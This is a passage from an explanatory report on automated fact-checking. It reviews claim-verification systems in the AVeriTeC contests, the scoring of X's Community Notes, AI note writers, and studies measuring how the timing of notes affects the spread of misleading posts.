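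The design came third in 2024 and first in 2025, when it used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Ullrich and Drchal attribute the win mainly to how much text the model could read, up to about 60,000 characters per claim, whereas the baseline worked with individual sentences. Making only one request per claim also left enough time to run a larger model within the one-minute limit.

The 2025 runner-up had more steps, and its developers' tests partly support this explanation. In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the reference evidence their system covered as they changed its search and added steps.

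| Version | Reference evidence covered by ten items |
|---|---|
| Individual sentences | 37.4% |
| Whole documents | 52.2% |
| Whole documents, then summaries | 48.7% |
| Whole documents, summaries, then answers written to fit each question | 55.6% |

Reading whole documents made the biggest difference. The two extra steps together added 3.4 points, although summarising alone made the result worse. With the other steps fixed, accuracy also varied with the model that chose the verdict: 58.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, 67.4% with Qwen3 8B and 69.2% with a compressed version of Qwen3 32B.

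The organisers built the knowledge stores with many queries for each claim, some taken from the annotators' questions and answers. AIC CTU's success therefore doesn't show that a system can skip asking questions before it searches, because the organisers had already done that step. For the 20 claims in the earlier AVeriTeC search test, Akhtar and colleagues added results for the claim alone and for the full set of queries.

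| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
| Machine-written questions | 9 of 20 |
| Annotators' questions | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build a knowledge store | 19 of 20 |

They then added the annotators' own documents to the stores, so that every claim had its evidence there. Searching such a store using only the claim is much easier than searching the web that way, as Pavlíček and colleagues' tests on small and large collections also suggest.

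*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that works without a prepared store of evidence. It plans its queries, searches Google, summarises each useful page, combines the summaries and reaches a verdict. If evidence is missing after it combines the summaries, it searches again. It uses Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, and takes about 79 seconds per claim on such a computer.

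ClaimCheck gave the right verdict for 76.4% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. This figure can't be compared with the contest scores, which also depend on the quality of the evidence. AIC CTU's 72% on the same claims is a fairer comparison, though that version used GPT-4o and a knowledge store. HerO, an earlier HUMANE system that used a much larger open model, reached 75.2%, or six fewer correct verdicts than ClaimCheck. GPT-4o with OpenAI's own web search reached 74.6% without any of ClaimCheck's steps, but nobody could stop it from reading pages published after the claim. ClaimCheck restricted its searches by date, which reduces such leaks but doesn't reliably prevent them.

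Putta and colleagues also used 100 claims to test how much each step depended on letting the model reason at length before answering. Accuracy was 75% with reasoning on in all four steps and 54% with it off in all four.

| Step | Reasoning off in this step only | Reasoning on in this step only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the search | 71% | 59% |
| Summarising pages | 66% | 60% |
| Combining the evidence | 72% | 60% |
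| Reaching a verdict | 65% | 61% |

Summarising and reaching a verdict suffered most when reasoning was removed. The paper's conclusion emphasises combining the evidence and reaching a verdict, even though combining the evidence had the smallest loss in the table. With 100 claims, a difference of three or four points is only three or four claims, so the test can't reliably rank planning against combining. The test also measures the value of reasoning within each step, not whether the steps should be separate. To answer that, Putta and colleagues would have needed a version that gave the same model the same evidence in a single request.

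Swapping the model while keeping the steps has given inconsistent results. *DEFAME*, which also divides the work into stages, ranged in accuracy from 49.3% to 70.5% on AVeriTeC with four models. ClaimCheck did about as well with a model eight times larger, but only 67% of its verdicts were right with OpenAI's o4-mini. Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B in AIC CTU with GPT-4o, and the score fell from 33.17% to 26.90%. Developers write their instructions for a particular model, so these tests measure both how good the new model is and how well the instructions suit it.

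Systems with more steps did better in the 2026 contest, though the steps may not be the reason. HUMANE, which asked and answered questions repeatedly, succeeded on 192 of the 352 claims. ADA-AGGR, which wrote its questions once, succeeded on 189. AIC CTU, which still used one request to produce its questions, answers and verdict, succeeded on 122. Its evidence covered 33% of the reference evidence on average, compared with 54% for HUMANE and 46% for ADA-AGGR, so its weaker result may be due more to its search than to its single request. The three teams also used different models, which may have affected the results.

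ADA-AGGR provided the most direct test of removing a step. It used question answering only to choose relevant images, and removing that step saved a lot of computing time with little loss of performance. Cao and colleagues say the contest left three questions open: whether systems need to write questions, whether they need to answer them after finding evidence, and whether asking again helps. No team had compared repeated and one-off questioning in a controlled test.

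The teams no longer disagreed about how to reach a verdict from the evidence. Every system in 2026 gave the model all the evidence at once, rather than judging each item separately and combining the results.

The tests support separate steps more strongly for finding evidence than for what follows. Searching the web with only the claim misses too much, but once a capable model has the right passages, a separate program for the verdict seems to add little. This could change, because models newer than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the most recent in these contests, may be able to plan several searches within one request. They would still need good results from those searches. In the cross-benchmark study of retrieval, even Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with gold evidence than with the results of a single keyword search.

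### When splitting a claim helps

Developers can also add a step that splits a claim into parts and checks each one. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites two systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, in which this improved results. It also cites a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues in which splitting claims too finely sometimes made them worse.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a program that checks claims against a given document, found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into single facts. Each claim typically contained two to four facts and counted as supported only if the document supported all of them. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's results, and it sometimes improved and sometimes worsened those of smaller programs. It also multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four, so the paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

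If a program accepts a claim only when every part passes, errors accumulate as they do across a chain of steps. If a true claim has four parts and the program recognises each as true 90% of the time, it will accept the whole claim only about 66% of the time, assuming independent errors. False claims are less affected, since rejecting any one part is enough to reject the whole. Splitting claims into parts can therefore make a program more likely to reject them without making it better at telling true from false.

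The result also depends on whether the system finds evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares splitting with and without such evidence on three collections. On PHEMEPlus, F1 rose by 0.0625 when each part came with its own evidence, but almost didn't change when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another collection, MMM-Fact, splitting without matching evidence lowered macro F1 by 0.0672. Adding a splitting step without searching for evidence for each part may therefore make a system worse.

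Splitting can also change what a claim means. None of the work that Kekatos and colleagues reviewed has a test that guarantees the parts are all true exactly when the whole claim is. They add that even a split that preserves a claim's truth may lose what the claim implies. For example, the New York children's agency's claim about adoptions would split into two totals, one for each period, and a percentage increase. Evidence could support all three, but none of them would prompt a search for the yearly figures that revealed the slowdown.

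## Trials on fresh claims and live platforms

Unlike the archived claims used in most tests, a new claim may have no fact-check for a system to find on the day it appears. The few news reports about it may be wrong, and there is no settled verdict to score the system against.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a typical case. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. X's chatbot, Grok, at first called the result anomalous but added that the data might be incomplete. It rejected the claim only after corrections appeared online.

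### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their own system, RealTiCheck, on claims of this kind. It works in four stages:

1. It searches the web for news related to the claim.
2. It filters the results, keeping only mainstream news, only relevant documents, or only documents that pass both tests.
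3. A language model judges whether each remaining document supports the claim.
4. If the share of supporting documents reaches a set threshold, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise it is "not supported".

On existing test collections, RealTiCheck had a macro F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems. Keeping only mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Relevance mattered more than the type of outlet, which fits the earlier finding that irrelevant evidence can make a strong model perform worse than it does with no evidence.

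The threshold can decide the verdict. Suppose RealTiCheck finds eight documents and three support the claim, a share of 37.5%.

| Threshold | Supporting documents needed | Verdict with three |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 of 8 | Supported |
| Simple majority | 5 of 8 | Not supported |
| 75% | 6 of 8 | Not supported |

Arya and colleagues were surprised that a simple majority often did worse than other thresholds. They suggest choosing the threshold to suit the task. An outlet that most wants to avoid endorsing false claims would set a high threshold, but more true claims would then be labelled "not supported".

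In the live trial, seven professional fact-checkers checked 174 claims over six days. Every claim was less than 24 hours old, and the fact-checkers had to rely on the evidence available at the time. At the 75% threshold, they agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. At the 25% threshold, RealTiCheck's F1 for the "supported" label was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, it was 0.87.

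These are good results for first-day claims, but they describe only one of the two labels. F1 for a single label depends on how common that label is. If 71% of the claims had been supported, a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored 0.83 too. A true event that no newspaper has reported yet also gets the label "not supported", so the label doesn't mean that a claim is false. Someone still has to check the claims with that label, which are the ones a fact-checker would most want help with.

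### How Community Notes decides what to show

The largest trials of automated fact-checking have taken place on X, through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note on a misleading post and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The note appears under the post for everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

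X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Software estimates their viewpoints from their past ratings, using a model that Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

expected rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Viewpoints can be positive or negative, and in practice they correspond closely to right and left. If right-leaning raters like a note and left-leaning raters don't, the last term accounts for the pattern and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, the last term can't account for the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. Its status can change for two weeks and then locks.

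The model also holds back notes with few ratings, in effect by adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

helpfulness score = average surplus × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

The surplus is how much better a rating is than the rest of the model would predict. Suppose a note's average surplus is 0.6. With 10 ratings, its score is 0.6 × 10/19, or 0.32, and it stays hidden. With 18 ratings and the same average surplus, its score reaches 0.40 and it can appear. This stops a handful of friends from getting a note shown, but it also keeps good notes hidden until more people rate them. X has since added other scoring models, including one that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

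### Software that writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run AI note writers. A new writer has to pass an automatic test on 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that raters have liked. X then sets a daily limit based on how well the writer's notes do. A writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated, and people rate them under the same rules as any other note.

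The developers of two AI writers have described them in detail. Li and Bakker (2026) built one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and describe it in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs X. They built the Community Writer, the largest of the AI writers, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

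| Step | Li and Bakker's writer | Community Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the statement | X users flag posts | X users flag posts or ask Grok about them, and a model predicts which will get a successful note |
| Asking questions | No separate step; Grok chooses the searches | No separate step; two Grok models choose their own searches |
| Gathering evidence | Grok searches the web and X | The two models search the web and X, including images and video |
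| Reaching a verdict | GPT-5-mini decides whether a note is needed and writes it | Each model drafts up to three notes, and other models reject the weak ones |
| Deciding whether readers see it | Human raters | Human raters |

The software therefore does most of the fact-checking in Vlachos and Riedel's four steps, but users flag the posts and raters decide which notes appear. Some developers add another human check. DiResta, for example, approves every note her election bot drafts before it goes to the raters.

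AI writers' share of visible notes grew quickly. In autumn 2025, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. The busiest, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes since 1 September, according to Mantzarlis (2025) in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind the bots as a "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, however, DiResta had found that X ran the six dominant AI writers.

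### How well the AI notes did

Li and Bakker ran their AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. 18.0% of the human notes appeared publicly, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. This comparison favours the human notes, because people could write at any time, while the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings.

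To make a fairer comparison, they recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human one.

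Across all the ratings, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the statistical model, the advantage is about the same for raters well to the left (−0.5 on the viewpoint scale), but only about 0.01 for those equally far to the right (0.5). Since a note needs support from both sides, the gain in the centre may matter less than it appears.

The raters' reasons give some indication of which steps the writer handled well. Among ratings that found a note at least somewhat helpful, an average of 58.2% praised the sources of AI notes and 51.2% those of human notes. Critical raters were also less likely to call the AI notes biased, and they marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often. But 36.6% of critical ratings marked an AI note as not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The writer had often taken a joke, satire or an opinion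 literally and corrected it. This is a failure in the first step, choosing a statement worth checking, even though the evidence may have been sound.

An outside assessment from June 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes* by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes. It examined public data from September 2025 to March 2026 covering 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. The result seems to contradict the raw figures, but the two studies used different human notes. R Street counted human notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters see, while Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that users had flagged.

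R Street Institute also proposed a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those that reached a final rating of helpful or unhelpful. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. The measure is meant to separate a note's quality from the shortage of raters. But it also leaves out notes that many people rated without agreeing, so producing many divisive notes would not lower a writer's rate.

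Miller and colleagues report the platform's own figures for 2 to 29 June 2026. The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that appeared publicly, and its notes received 55% of the views of public notes. It wrote the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one, excluding notes that their authors later deleted. Of the posts with a publicly visible note, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had only AI notes.

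The Community Writer is very selective. In June its largest feed held 682,889 posts, which the software narrowed down as follows:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the model that predicts success | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Had a note shown publicly | 946 |

Even after all this filtering, raters approved a note on only about one in ten of the posts for which the writer submitted one.

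Both developers evaluated their own software, and both measured approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained one of their Grok models on what raters had previously found helpful, so its success shows that it learned raters' preferences. Those preferences probably overlap a lot with accuracy. In an earlier study they cite, 97% of the notes examined on Covid and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers. The model that predicts success may also lead the writer to avoid claims that are likely to divide raters, even important ones.

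### Waiting for people to rate

AI writers have increased the number of notes but have not made approval much faster. R Street Institute found that the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. Its figures imply that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes never reached a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting in June had fewer than ten ratings, the minimum for approval in practice.

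To save raters' time, the Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This helps explain how it produced 52% of publicly visible notes while using 22% of all ratings. It can do little to shorten the wait before writing starts, which also depends on people. Half of the posts in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived, because users had to notice them first. In the smallest feed, which required several explicit requests, the median age was about ten hours.

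X has also tried combining human and AI work. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to contributors' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. Revision made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes were published less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and the researchers identified a shortage of ratings as a key reason. Each revision counts as a new note, which probably makes the shortage worse. The comparison is not entirely fair because collaborative notes mostly dealt with posts that no other writer had covered.

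Laprevotte, at Harvard, estimated how many notes are held back only by a lack of ratings. He looked at 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every test in X's main model except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would pass that too if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

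His solution is to publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. He replayed this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. When both methods chose a note, his rule would have approved it sooner, by a median of 0.9 hours. One drawback was that the extra notes were of lower quality. Among raters X had picked at random, 85.8% of ratings on the extra notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published.

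Under the rule, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. X could therefore relax its rating requirements and publish more notes, but it would need some other protection against people who promote bad ones.

### Election claims that split the raters

More ratings would not have helped with the claim about Spencer Pratt. It came from a screenshot taken in the minute between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed. The first update covered one group of candidates, and the second covered the group that included Pratt. Across both updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration reviewed the official records and called the claim false.

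DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly disputed the claim, and none of the 60 appeared publicly. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but raters with different viewpoints had not agreed. Requiring that agreement makes a note credible to both sides but also lets one side block it, so better evidence or faster writing would probably have made no difference.

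One of the mistakes came from X's collaborative note tool. It checked whether the screenshot was genuine and wrote that Pratt had received no votes in that batch, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. The screenshot did match what news sites had briefly shown, but the claim was about the vote count, so the tool had found accurate evidence for the wrong question. Later versions of the note were correct.

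Other organisations have measured how many false election claims carry a note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in October 2026 that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts NewsGuard had identified carried notes. If both figures count posts, the sample had about 190. Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74%, as Fortune (2024) reported. Each group chose its own posts, so the figures don't show that coverage got worse. They also don't show whether nobody wrote a note or raters failed to approve one, and those two problems have different remedies.

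Meta's version of Community Notes covers even fewer of the claims that professionals check. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its system is still young and that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under its old fact-checking programme. Meta could be labelling more posts while missing most of those AFP checks if its contributors prefer different claims from the ones professionals choose.

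They also seem to write different things. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms and found that 1,669 were about American politics. Many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts, so a count of published notes overstates how many claims people have checked. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) valued the extra coverage from community systems in general but complained about uneven quality, bias and slow publication.

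### Checking 82 images overnight

A single expert can use an automated system to check claims without waiting for a crowd. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built in about a month, drawing on eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers. In November 2026 he gave it 82 new photographs from X, some real, some fake and some misleadingly captioned. He let it run overnight without supervision, and by morning it had nearly finished.

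One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition was not due out until June 2005. Neither the caption nor an ordinary search for the picture would have led anyone to check that date. The agent also traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wore a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt.

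Caulfield called the results brilliant, but he judged them himself and gave no error rate. He had also selected the pictures, so the agent didn't have to decide what was worth checking. Many of its answers relied on earlier fact-checks, which is sensible in practice but makes the test easier. The agent couldn't read SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand to a couple of the results, which took about thirty seconds. He says a person still has to validate the output, but he expects every fact-checker to be supervising batches of AI checks by mid-2027. The time saved will depend on how long it takes to validate 82 answers properly, which he didn't measure.

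## What a late verdict costs while a claim spreads

Caulfield's agent took a night to check 82 images. That is quick for fact-checking, but a post on X typically gets more than half of its reposts in that time. To measure the effect of such delays, researchers count how often people share a post, and when. X can supply these counts minute by minute, but they don't measure whether anyone believed the claim. Finding that out takes experiments on readers.

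### How fast false news travels

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known measurements in *The spread of true and false news online*, a study of about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. They sorted the stories into true and false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with each other 95% to 98% of the time.

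Vosoughi and colleagues then followed each chain of retweets, called a cascade. A cascade's depth is the number of steps from the original tweet to the most distant retweet. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. No true story went deeper than ten, while false ones reached 19. At every depth, more people retweeted false stories than true ones.

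These figures cover only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which limits what we can conclude from them. The true stories were ones that somebody had thought worth doubting, whereas most ordinary news is never fact-checked. The false ones had probably spread further than the average falsehood, because fact-checkers choose claims partly by their reach. The data also stop in 2017, before Community Notes existed.

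Some of the contrast is a matter of size. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the differences in structure between true and false cascades disappear when researchers compare cascades of the same size. False stories in the sample tended to reach more people, but true and false stories that reached the same number of people spread in much the same pattern.

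For a fact-checker, how much time is left matters more than the comparison with true news. In *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) measured how quickly tweets were retweeted when someone had proposed a Community Note that never became visible. About half of the retweets came in the first 5 hours and 80% within 16 hours.

The usual measure of how fast a post spreads is its half-life, the time it takes to receive half of the reposts counted over a fixed period. On X, the half-life is about six hours when reposts are counted over 36 hours.

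### What happens after a note appears

The largest study of how corrections affect this spread is *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026). It covers 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, which people had reposted more than 431 million times. Contributors had proposed at least one note on every post. A note became visible on 36,082 of the posts and on none of the other 201,098.

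A simple comparison of reposts before and after a note would exaggerate its effect, because posts fade anyway. Chuai and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

1. They paired each post that had a visible note with a similar post that had none, matching them on things like the author's followers, the topic and the tone.
2. They gave the second post an imaginary note at the same age as the first post's real one.
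3. They compared how steeply reposts fell for the two posts, from the hours just before the note to the 12 hours after it.

In simplified form, the calculation is

effect = 1 − (reposts after / reposts before, with a note) / (reposts after / reposts before, without a note)

Suppose both posts get 100 reposts an hour at first. The one without a note drops to 50 and the one with a note drops to 20. The note therefore cuts the hourly rate by 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. The post with a note loses 80 reposts an hour, but it would have lost 50 of those without the note, so the note accounts for the other 30.

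Across the matched posts, the effect was 61.2%. It grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note appeared to 53.0% in the second and 67.4% in the twelfth.

The method assumes that the two groups would have faded at the same rate without the notes. Chuai and colleagues found only negligible differences between the groups' trends beforehand, and a placebo test with no real notes showed no effect. But if news outlets debunk a claim, their coverage may lead raters to approve a note and other people to stop sharing the post at about the same time. Matching on the author and the topic can't rule this out.

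X's published recommendation code doesn't demote posts that carry notes, so the drop seems to come from people deciding not to share. The drop was about the same among left-leaning and right-leaning users, at 62.5% and 62.6%. People who had never interacted with the post's author responded more strongly (68.2%) than people who had (58.6%). The effect was weaker for accounts with many followers and for posts about politics or health, which are often the ones fact-checkers most want to correct.

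Notes also led authors to delete their posts. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold for showing them than for posts whose notes scored just below it. If 10% of authors would have deleted a post anyway, a displayed note would raise that share to about 18%. Deleting a post stops it from spreading, but Renault and colleagues couldn't retrieve repost counts for deleted posts, so their estimate of the effect on sharing leaves out this benefit.

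Many articles still quote an earlier version of the study, which Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) released under a slightly different title. The figures have since changed a little.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 237,677 | 237,180 |
| Fall in reposts after a note appears | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| Fall in the first hour | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| Average fall over the first 36 hours of a post | 15.3% | 14.9% |
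| Estimated fall if every note appeared at hour two | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Increase in the odds of deletion | 103.4% | 94.3% |
| Median delay before a note appears | 18.1 hours | 18.1 hours |

The 2024 version gives a half-life of 6.25 hours for posts with visible notes and 5.75 hours for posts without. The 2026 version repeats the 6.25-hour figure in its results but uses 5.75 hours in its discussion. Notes remove some of the later reposts, which should shorten the half-life, so the posts with notes would probably have spread for longer even without them.

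### The arithmetic of a late note

A note can't undo reposts that have already happened, so its total effect depends on how many are still to come:

reposts prevented = effect × share of reposts still to come

If reposts decay exponentially, meaning that the number still to come halves in every half-life, then

share still to come = 0.5^(hours since posting / half-life)

With a half-life of 5.75 hours, about 11% of a post's reposts (0.5^(18.1/5.75)) are still to come when a note appears after 18.1 hours. The note prevents 62% of those, or 7% of the total. The table gives the results for other delays.

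| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 49% |
| 5.75 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 24% | 15% |
| 18.1 hours | 11% | 7% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 3% |

The newer figures, 61.2% and 6.25 hours, give almost the same answers: 49% at two hours and 8% at 18.1 hours.

Chuai and colleagues' simulation put the benefit at hour two at 53.1% in the 2024 version, slightly above the formula's 49%. One likely reason is that early notes work better. In that version, notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after posting cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. Putting 68% into the formula gives 53% at hour two. The close match is partly luck, because the formula applies the full effect at once, whereas the real effect builds up over several hours. The data also include little evidence about hour two, since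 the earliest note appeared 1.2 hours after its post and only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours.

The assumption of exponential decay fails for older posts. With a half-life of 5 hours, 11% of retweets should remain after 16 hours, but Renault and colleagues found 20%. Retweeting slows faster than the formula implies at first, then continues for longer. A note that cut the remaining retweets by 62% at that point would prevent 12% of all retweets, not 7%. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the effect of late notes, though its general pattern is right.

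The formula's result for the median delay is also a misleading estimate of the average benefit. Suppose one note appears after 2 hours and prevents 49% of reposts, while another appears after 34.2 hours and prevents 1%. Their average delay is 18.1 hours, and they prevent an average of 25%. A few fast notes account for most of the prevented reposts, which helps explain why Chuai and colleagues' estimate of the actual average, 14.9%, is about twice the formula's 7% or 8%.

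The 14.9% figure is the average of each post's percentage drop, so a post with 50 reposts counts as much as one with 50,000. The mean number of reposts per post instead fell by 19%, from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792. The most widely shared posts must therefore have lost a larger share of their reposts than the rest. Renault and colleagues' explanation is that notes tend to appear sooner on posts that many people see.

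### How a large effect can leave no visible trace

Two other teams studied the same question with different methods. Renault and colleagues compared 575 tweets whose notes had only just qualified to appear with 711 whose notes had narrowly missed. As a check, they matched 1,700 tweets to others that had spread almost identically up to the moment of the note. Notes cut later retweets by 49.1% in the first comparison and 52.4% in the second.

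| Study | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues (2026 version) | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Renault and colleagues | 49.1% | 16.3% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% |

All three researchers on the Renault study also worked on Chuai's, so the teams are not completely independent. Two differences may explain the gap between 49% and 61%. Renault and colleagues looked at notes that had barely passed, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher helpfulness scores had larger effects. Chuai's data also run six months later, and the effect grew over time, from 24.5% in the first month after the public launch to 70.5% by the end, according to the 2024 version.

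Renault and colleagues mention only one randomised experiment on Community Notes, which X ran itself in 2021. It found 25% to 34% fewer retweets. Random assignment is the best way to isolate the effect of a note, but this was a pilot and X did not publish the data. The result is close to Chuai's estimate for the first months after launch.

Slaughter and colleagues show most directly how much timing matters. Total reposts fell by 24.9% for the quarter of posts that received notes fastest, but by only 0.1% for the slowest quarter. The slowest notes may still have informed the people who saw them.

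By contrast, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that retweets and likes of misleading tweets had fallen overall since the system's introduction. They suggested that the notes came too late. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, call it curious that one study found a 61% reduction and another, with some of the same authors, found no effect.

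The 61% reduction applies only to reposts made after a note appears, whereas the roll-out study used each tweet's final total, most of which had accumulated before any note. Renault and colleagues add that without hour-by-hour counts, nobody could compare a tweet's spread before and after its note.

It also covered an earlier period. Borenstein and colleagues describe it as the more recent of the two studies, but Renault and colleagues were already citing a 2023 version. If early notes cut later reposts by 24.5% and arrived with 11% of reposts still to come, they would have prevented less than 3% of the total. Retweet counts vary so widely between posts that such a small change would be very hard to detect.

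Most posts with a proposed note never get a visible one, which reduces the overall effect further. If the average saving of 430 reposts applied to all 36,082 posts with visible notes, the notes would have prevented about 15.5 million reposts. People reposted the posts in the study 431 million times, so the notes would have reduced the total by about 3.5%. That estimate is probably too high, because the comparison required 12 hours of data after each note and the records ended at 36 hours. It therefore probably left out many notes that appeared after the first day and prevented few reposts.

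A note can therefore cut further sharing of a post by more than half while total sharing of misleading posts barely changes. To increase the overall effect, X would have to show notes sooner or show them on more posts. More persuasive notes would help much less, because even a perfect note at 18.1 hours could prevent only the 11% to 20% of reposts still to come.

### Where the hours go

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, studied delays in 30,791 English notes on health claims, written up to August 2025. They measured how long someone took to write the first note, and then how long raters took to reach a first verdict of helpful or not helpful.

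| | From post to first note | From first note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter, at most | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Median | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Slowest quarter, at least | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Slowest tenth, at least | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues add the two medians to get a total of 17.6 hours. This sum may differ from the median for the whole process, because the notes that took longest to write need not be the ones that took longest to rate. But it is close to the 18.1 hours that Chuai and colleagues measured directly. The last column gives times only for notes that reached a verdict, and 87.9% of the notes never did.

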